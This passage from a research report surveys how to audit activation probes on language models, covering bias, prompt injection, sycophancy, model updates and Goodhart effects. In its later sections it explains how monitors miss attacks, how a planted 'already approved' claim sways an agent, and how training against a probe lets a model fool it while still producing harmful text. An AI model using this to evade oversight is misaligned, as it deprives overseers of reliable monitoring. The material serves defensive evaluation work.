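| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss of general ability was small except in Gemma-3 12B. A greater concern is that model's interview rate, which rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain all of this rise. The largest gap the study reports for its averaged results is 12 points. Even if this model's race and gender gaps had both been that large, raising everyone to the level of the most favoured group would have added only about 12 points to the average. Removing a direction can thus make a model stricter or more lenient with everyone, so an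 employer would need to check that the model still picks suitable candidates.

A company that screens applicants through another company's API can measure the gap but can't remove it this way.

### Newer hiring studies

A much larger test found bias in the same direction. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, had 29 models choose between pairs of candidates for 177 occupations, with 70,800 choices per model. The résumés stated gender, race and disability explicitly. In models further trained to follow instructions and social norms, the odds of selection were 13% higher for women than for comparable men and 8% higher for Black than for White candidates, but 6% lower for disabled candidates. Ten comparisons of models before and after this training showed that it increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about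 fivefold and the disability penalty about two and a half times.

Wang and colleagues also looked inside three of the models, using a measure that is closer to use than a probe is. The models answered "1" or "2" to pick a candidate. Changing one label on the first candidate, for instance to "disabled", changes the activation at the last token, and the researchers measured how far that change points towards "1":

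effect = (h_changed − h_original) · (w₁ − w₂)

Here *w₁* and *w₂* are the model's own weights for scoring the two answers. Unlike a probe, this measure counts only changes along the direction that decides the answer. In Olmo-3-32B, the further training shifted the effect at the last layer by +0.44 for Black candidates, +0.27 for women and −0.08 for disabled candidates, which matches the pattern in the models' choices. The measure is less conclusive at earlier layers, because later layers can still cancel the effect.

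A model's activations can also differ between social groups when its decisions do not. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, computed an "expertise" direction from sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and their opposites. Adding this direction to the activations of Gemma-2 2B raised the share of applicants the model would hire from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 25%. Applicants' positions along the direction differed by race and gender, but hiring rates did not differ significantly.

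Fuentes and Mueller may be right to conclude that tests of behaviour alone underestimate bias, but the evidence is mixed. Pushing a model's representations strongly along a direction can change its decisions even if the small natural differences between groups along that direction never do. In Llama 3 8B, rejected applicants often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so that model was evidently relying on something else. For a separate test with professional questions, the paper's text describes differences between racial groups, but a figure caption reports no significant ones. A gap between groups in a model's internal representations is best treated as a reason to test the model under more realistic conditions, where Karvonen and Marks found that apparently fair models became biased.

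### What a model infers about its user

Chatbots can also treat users differently according to traits that they infer from the conversation. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu et al., 2024) describes a prototype that reads these inferences from a chatbot's activations and displays them beside the conversation, where users can change them. The researchers didn't expect the readings to be fully reliable, and compared the dashboard to early fuel gauges in cars, which swung wildly with the car's motion but still showed whether there was any fuel left.

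Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, offer a less structured view. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations mention user traits implied by the context, such as gender or occupation, and do so more reliably as training continues. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations described the user as someone whose first language was "really" Russian. The model had apparently treated the user differently because of a wrong guess about their background. But the explanations also contain invented details, so a mention of the user's gender could be a guess by the model that writes them.

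The early dashboard work relied on artificial conversations, and real ones reveal much less about the user. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two collections of conversations by people who had reported their own traits. When choosing between two equally common groups, the best probes reached an F1 score of about 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With all groups included, the best scores were around 0.40.

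The researchers also added questions about matters such as salary or medical care to the end of each conversation, and compared the answers of three models. Where the salary that a model recommended differed significantly between groups, the most distant groups were on average $360 apart. Individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. The subject of the conversation mattered more than the user's group. For Gemma 3 12B, the average difference between two users' recommended salaries was:

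| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

The recommended amount differs by at most $14 between user groups but by at least $173 between conversation topics. It is higher for users who have been talking about luxury travel and lower for those who have been looking for a job. Younger users talk about job searches more often, so they receive slightly lower amounts even if the model never detects their age.

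### Proxies and scattered traces

A proxy is a detail that stands in for a trait. For example, a topic can stand in for age, or a postcode for ethnicity. A model may infer ethnicity from a postcode and use the inferred ethnicity in a decision, in which case removing the ethnicity direction should help. But if it has learned to treat postcodes differently without representing ethnicity, removing the direction does nothing.

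Karvonen and Marks found evidence of the first kind. They removed the names from the résumés and added membership of an alumni group from either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. Removing the race direction largely closed the gap, even though they had computed that direction without any information about colleges. The topic effects in real conversations look more like the second kind.

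Deleting names from résumés is weak protection against bias. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash inferred gender with an F1 score of 0.91 from anonymised résumés that listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The score fell to 0.25 when languages were the only one of these details left, but the model could still infer ethnicity from them.

A single direction may also miss part of a trait, because models represent it in several ways. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, studied clinical notes that state a patient's race directly or hint at it, for instance by mentioning an interpreter. In Llama 3.1 8B, direct mentions of Black patients were associated with words such as "African", and indirect ones with "Haiti" and "Caribbean". Reversing the units most closely tied to race changed some biased predictions but left substantial effects. The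 researchers looked for these units only in the last four layers, so some of the remaining effects may have come from earlier layers.

Removing too much is also a risk, because a model that can't represent a patient's sex may give worse medical advice. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tried to separate stereotypes from legitimate recognition in Gemma-2 9B by switching off selected features of a sparse autoencoder. In one case, this reduced stereotyped links between gender and profession by 6% and slightly improved the model's recognition of the gender of names. But switching off features selected in the same way for education increased the bias. An auditor therefore has to repeat the measurement after every removal, for each trait and task.

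Paired tests have a related weakness, because changing a name can change more than one trait. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for biases that models don't mention. The search changes names and pronouns in résumés, and one substitution turns "Neil" into "Neila", a much rarer name. If the model's decision changes, the cause might be the name's rarity rather than its gender. Using many names for each group reduces this problem.

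### Which gap to measure

Paired applications measure equal treatment, meaning that the same application gets the same decision whoever submits it. A model can pass this test and still produce very different results for two groups. Suppose that a lender's model approves 70% of applicants from one district and 50% from another, and ignores ethnicity. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the first district, the approval rates are

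A: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

B: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54%

The paired test finds no gap because changing an applicant's ethnicity never changes the decision, but approval rates differ by 12 points. Whether that difference is unfair depends on why the model treats the districts differently, which can't be determined from its activations.

Measured bias also depends on the reference the auditor chooses. Shan and Mueller measured gender and race stereotypes by how far the model's answers departed from an even split, but for education they used actual employment statistics. If 90% of workers in a profession are women, a model that assigns 90% of cases to women counts as strongly biased relative to an even split, at a distance of 0.53 bits, but as unbiased relative to the employment statistics.

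For disability, even identical treatment may be the wrong standard. Wang and colleagues point out that US law on race and gender centres on equal treatment, while disability law also requires reasonable accommodation. If an applicant has a two-year employment gap because of illness, a fair assessment may need to take the illness into account, which would be harder if the disability direction were removed.

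### The privacy cost

Comparing groups in live traffic requires knowing which group each user belongs to. Most users don't say, and a probe that guesses creates a record of sensitive traits they never chose to disclose. *DAIQ* (2025) gives models neutral questions, asks them to infer the writer's gender or race, and counts any answer other than declining as a failure. A monitor that labels every user by ethnicity would deliberately make the kind of inference that this test counts as a failure.

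The guesses also make the measurement worse. Suppose a probe assigns people to two equally large groups with 70% accuracy, and its errors have nothing to do with how the model treats them. Each inferred group then contains 30% of people from the other one, so a true gap of 10 points appears as

(0.7 − 0.3) × 10 = 4 points

An operator who knew the accuracy could correct for this, but would need many more cases to get a reliable figure. If the errors depend on the topic, as seems likely, the correction would also be wrong.

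Most audits can avoid collecting information about real users. Karvonen and Marks, for example, assigned names to résumés themselves and computed the directions from artificial text. An operator can repeat paired tests on invented or altered cases whenever the model or the prompt changes. To find effects that appear only in real conversations, the operator can ask volunteers to report their traits, as the participants in the conversation studies did, without recording anyone else's.

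## Testing whether a monitor adds information and keeps working

A probe with a high AUROC may detect only what a text classifier would also detect, and it may stop working after the next update to the model. An ordinary test score doesn't reveal either problem, so an auditor should ask for further tests, starting with a comparison against monitors that use only the text.

### Comparison with the text alone

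A probe might pick up signs that an affordable text monitor misses, even though a good enough reader of the text could in principle find everything the probe can. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested one version of this idea by asking whether a monitor needs the activations from the run in which the model gave its answer, or does just as well when the model reprocesses the transcript under different conditions.

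In their sycophancy task, a model read an anecdote from an online forum and judged whether its author was in the wrong. It answered once without a hint and once with a hint, which was a user's opinion such as "I think the author is in the wrong". The monitor had to determine from the run with the hint alone whether the hint had changed the answer. The transcript shows that the answer agrees with the user, but not what the model would have said without the hint, so activations could plausibly help. The researchers tested two Qwen3 models and two Gemma 4 models.

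In the prompt injection task, an agent decided whether to accept a proposed change to a program. The data it retrieved included a planted claim that a human had already approved the change. The monitor had to determine whether the agent would have rejected the change without that claim. This task used only the two smaller models, because the larger ones accepted or rejected nearly everything.

The monitor was a small adapter that switched on after the conversation and answered a yes-or-no question about it. It could use the model's computations at every layer and token, so a weak result couldn't be due to a poor choice of layer. As a check, the researchers either added a random vector to the model's activations or subtracted it. The monitor learned to report which they had done, even though the text contained no trace of it.

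They then trained separate monitors on three altered versions of each conversation. The paraphrased version reworded the user's text. The serialized version kept every word but packed the conversation into a single message. The system-prompted version added a note before the unchanged conversation, explaining that the conversation was a replay. They trained every monitor to predict what had happened in the original run. The table gives AUROCs for the sycophancy task.

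| What the monitor used | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| System-prompted version | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Serialized version | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased version | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Only the model's confidence in its answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original activations gave the best average score on every model, but their lead over the best altered version was at most 0.014. For Qwen3 32B, the monitor ranked about 3% of pairs wrongly with the original activations, compared with about 4% with the best altered version. For Gemma 4 12B, the lead over two of the altered versions was too small to distinguish from chance. In the prompt injection task, the lead was about 0.01 on both models.

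The measure in the last row of the table doesn't require a trained monitor. It is how strongly the model preferred the hinted answer, since a model with only a slight preference would probably have answered differently without the hint. In the prompt injection task, this measure was nearly useless for Qwen3 14B, at 0.56. For Gemma 4 12B it reached 0.82, slightly above the 0.80 of the monitor on original activations, though the difference was within the margin of error.

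For roughly one anecdote in seven, rewording the story changed the answer the model gave without the hint, and so changed whether the hint had made a difference. All the monitors did worse on these borderline cases, and the confidence measure's score fell by up to 0.275. The monitor on original activations was still the best on every model, often by a wider margin than before.

All three altered versions still use activations from the same model, so the study doesn't compare the monitor with a separate text classifier. But it shows that most of the monitor's success comes from what the model computes whenever it processes the transcript. An auditor who has only stored conversations can therefore run them through the model again with little loss in the monitor's performance.

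Oldfield and colleagues also discuss three studies that found little or no consistent gain from activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods that turn activations into text, using simple questions such as which currency a country has. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better method answered 64% correctly on average, but the same model also scored 64% when it read only the text. With Ministral 8B, reading the text scored higher, 68% to 61%. The model that wrote the descriptions tended to answer from its own knowledge when it had learned facts that the inspected model lacked.

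Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function whose parameters were called "max" and "min", and renaming them "a" and "b" almost eliminated the error. Opus predicted such effects no better when it could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or a tool that answers questions about activations. These tools had been useful in audits of models with deliberately implanted faults, but that success may not carry over to behaviour that nobody implanted.

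Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes trained on another model's activations generally did about as well as probes trained on the model's own. One reason is that two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On factual questions where only one model was right, probes on the model's own activations did slightly better, closing about 5% of the gap to a perfect score. They did no better on mathematics questions where only one model was right.

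A fair comparison between a probe and a text monitor gives the text monitor all the text that the activations depend on. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that probes predicted a model's decision only slightly better than a classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt, but much better once the model had reasoned about the decision. But the classifier used only the prompt, so a text monitor that was also given the reasoning might have done as well as the probes.

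The comparison should also include the model's output probabilities if the operator has them. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe for reliance on shortcuts in physics problems beat every monitor that used only text or behaviour. But its lead over a simple measure of uncertainty in the model's output was 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the probe may have added nothing.

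The most direct test is to combine the probe's score with the best text monitor's score and check whether the combination beats the text monitor alone on new data. If it doesn't, there is no evidence that the probe adds information. The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ did well in this kind of test on recorded attacks.

A probe that adds no information can still be worth using because it is fast and needs little compute, like the one in the Gemini evaluation. To screen all traffic, an operator needs a probe that is nearly as accurate as a text monitor that uses much more compute, whether or not the probe detects anything that isn't visible in the text. The comparison should then be between monitors that use the same amount of compute.

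### Topic, length and wording

A probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies the fault in the test data, such as a topic or a style of phrasing. The simplest check is to compare the probe with a classifier that only counts words. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones. The probes classified more than 98% of new prompts from the same collections correctly, but classifiers that only counted words and short phrases usually achieved over 95%. On harmful prompts from other collections, the probes caught at most 43%, and in one case none.

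To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in each prompt while keeping the sentence structure. They then had it rephrase some of these harmless versions.

| Test prompts | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original harmful prompts ("How to make a bomb") | 99–100% |
| Harmless versions with the same structure ("How to make a bread") | 8–37% |
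| Harmless versions, rephrased | 83–100% |

The probes flagged most of the harmless versions until the phrasing changed, so they were mainly detecting phrasing. They also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "kill" in "how to kill a Python process."

These results point to a problem with the training data more than with probes in general. The harmless training examples came from ordinary sets of questions and instructions, and few if any resembled harmful requests, so training rarely penalised a probe for responding to phrasing. In Google DeepMind's comparison of probes with sparse autoencoders, a plain probe was almost perfect even though some of the harmless prompts quoted harmful requests.

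As a standard test of whether a probe detects more than phrasing, an auditor can write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they are harmful and count how often the probe scores the harmful one higher. A probe that detects only phrasing will score the harmful prompt higher in about half the pairs.

Matched examples are essential when two properties always occur together in the data. Suppose a builder collects 500 false statements by telling a model to lie and 500 true ones by telling it to be honest. A probe that detects only the instruction classifies every statement correctly, and collecting more data of the same kind would never reveal the problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this problem perfect aliasing. If half the false statements and half the true ones follow an instruction to lie, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.5 for falsehood.

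The length of a response can affect a probe's scores, which is easy to overlook because length has nothing to do with meaning. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) used probes to detect models that exploit flaws in how training scores their answers. Simple probes that averaged over tokens or read only the last one were highly sensitive to response length. To check for this, an auditor can measure how well length alone predicts the label, then compare the probe's scores among replies of similar length.

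Training a probe on shuffled labels can reveal mistakes in the procedure. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified which of ten emotions a text described 63.6% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the training labels, accuracy fell to 10.6%, close to the 10% expected by chance. A much higher figure would have suggested a mistake, such as using the test data to choose the best of many layers. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any shortcut, so this test can't show whether the probe relies on one. Comparing the probe with a classifier that uses word frequencies is more informative. That classifier was 54.6% accurate, so the activations added nine points.

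### New languages, lengths, subjects and real traffic

A probe can pass all these tests and still fail on data unlike its training set. The linear probe in the Gemini evaluation missed nearly every attack in long prompts, and several detectors described earlier did worse when the language or subject changed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested probes meant to detect whether a model treats its situation as a test. One had an AUROC of 0.931 on one benchmark but below 0.5, worse than guessing, on WildChat conversations.

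AUROC can also hide a failure, because it stays the same if all scores rise or fall by the same amount. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the operator sets the threshold at 2.33 to get 1% false positives. If all scores shift this way when the same probe processes requests in another language, the threshold no longer gives 1% false positives, even though AUROC is unchanged.

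| Scores in the new language | AUROC | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| All lower by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |
| All higher by 1 | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |

The auditor should ask for recall and the false positive rate at the threshold in use, separately for each language, subject and range of lengths. A large difference between groups is a failure even if the overall figures look good.

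Monitors should be tested separately on real traffic, because Alfano and colleagues found that, at fixed thresholds, conversations from real use were harder to classify than their synthetic ones. Their probe and the text monitors all did worse on passages that came after a lot of other text, though differences in content may partly explain this.

Reviewing a random sample of live traffic can show how many false alarms a probe raises, but it reveals little about recall. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains about one harmful case. To estimate recall, an operator can send known harmful requests through the live system and count how many trigger an alarm. These requests may be easier to detect than those of real attackers, so the result probably overestimates recall.

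### After every model update

Operators change their models often, and any change can leave a probe out of date. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and applied the original probes unchanged. Each probe was trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests or personal information, or to distinguish unsafe prompts from similar safe ones. Repeating this for six layers and five training samples gave 2,520 comparisons.

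| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share that lost 0.05 or more | Share that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five methods) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with separate adapters | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| The same adapters merged into the model | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning with adapters on a quantized model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization barely affected the probes. Fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of about one probe in seven below 0.70, the point at which Duan counts a probe as unusable. It made almost no difference whether the adapters were kept separate or merged into the model, so the change in the weights caused the failures rather than the way the operator ran the model.

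The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes requests and 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe prompts from lookalikes. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information, which may help explain the 57% figure.

These changes in AUROC understate the practical loss. For harmful requests, the median loss in AUROC was only 0.024, but the median loss in recall at a 1% false positive rate was ten percentage points.

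The information usually remained after the update. New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. A probe can fail even though the information is still there. Suppose, for example, that activations had two numbers and the probe's score was the first.

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before the update | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
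| Old probe's score | 2 | −2 |
| Activation after the update | (0, 2) | (0, −2) |
| Old probe's score | 0 | 0 |

The two requests are as far apart as before, but along a direction that the old probe ignores. The operator can repair this without labels by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a table *A* that turns new activations back into old ones. One way to do this is to minimise

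average of ‖A h_new − h_old‖²

In the example, *A* only has to swap the two numbers. The old probe then works on A h_new.

Duan tried this kind of realignment in 216 cases. In 105 of them, the probe had not lost enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half its loss or reached an AUROC of 0.70. This standard is lenient, but the typical result was much better. The best realigned probes for harmful requests scored 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update. When Duan deliberately mismatched the prompts, the repair failed, as expected if the method depends on real correspondences between the two models.

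Computing the pairs requires the old model, so the operator should record that model's activations before retiring it. The operator can fit the table without labels but needs them to confirm that the repair worked. The study covers only two small models and mainly probes that read the last token of the prompt, so its percentages may not apply to larger models or other designs. Still, its results strongly support retesting every probe after any fine-tuning and at least spot-checking probes after quantization.

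Changes in the serving software matter less, at least for probes that read prompts. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that changing the numerical precision, or the number of requests processed together, altered fewer than one verdict in a thousand. During replies, the same small differences sometimes changed the words the model wrote, which changed the verdict. However, an accidental change of precision did hurt Rathmayr and colleagues' hallucination probes, so even these changes are worth checking.

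The check should compare verdicts case by case. If a probe gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong before a change and a different 50 wrong after it, its accuracy stays at 95%, but 100 verdicts have changed.

### Determined opponents and training against the monitor

People who try to evade probes can succeed, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their own probes. An auditor should therefore ask for results from skilled testers who tried to evade the monitor being audited, as well as its recall on recorded attacks.

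A developer can also spoil a probe without any attacker, by training the model to get low scores from it. The hope is that the model will stop producing harmful content. But training changes whatever lowers the score most easily, and for a linear probe that may be just a shift of the activation *h* against the probe's weights *w*:

w · (h − c w) + b = (w · h + b) − c ‖w‖²

The probe in the first section had w = (1.5, 0.5, −2.0) and gave one token a score of 1.0, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 73%. Since ‖w‖² is 6.5, a shift with c = 0.5 lowers the score to −2.25 and the probability to about 10%. If later layers learn to compensate for the shift, the model can still write the same harmful text. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

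*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared two ways of training against probes, using models that comply with harmful requests, including a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal behaviour. When the probe stayed fixed, its score fell but the model kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers kept refitting the probe to the model's changing activations, harmful answers became much less common. A newly trained probe could still detect harmful content about as well as before training.

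However, the improved model rarely refused. When the researchers asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, it gave a recipe for chicken fajitas that it called a "bomb dish". That answer is harmless, but most developers would prefer a clear refusal.

Whether a probe keeps working also depends on the training method. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that probes remained usable when the model learned from preferences between pairs of answers, but that the model partly evaded the probe when the probe's score was added as a penalty during ordinary fine-tuning.

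A developer can also run the generated text through an unchanged copy of the original model and score it from that copy's activations. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), this preserved monitoring better than training directly through the probe, although monitoring still got somewhat worse in the final layers of one model. With long training, the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which score low for harm but are unhelpful. A developer who trains on probe scores therefore has to test the model's behaviour separately, and should check whether monitoring still works by using new probes that played no part in the training.
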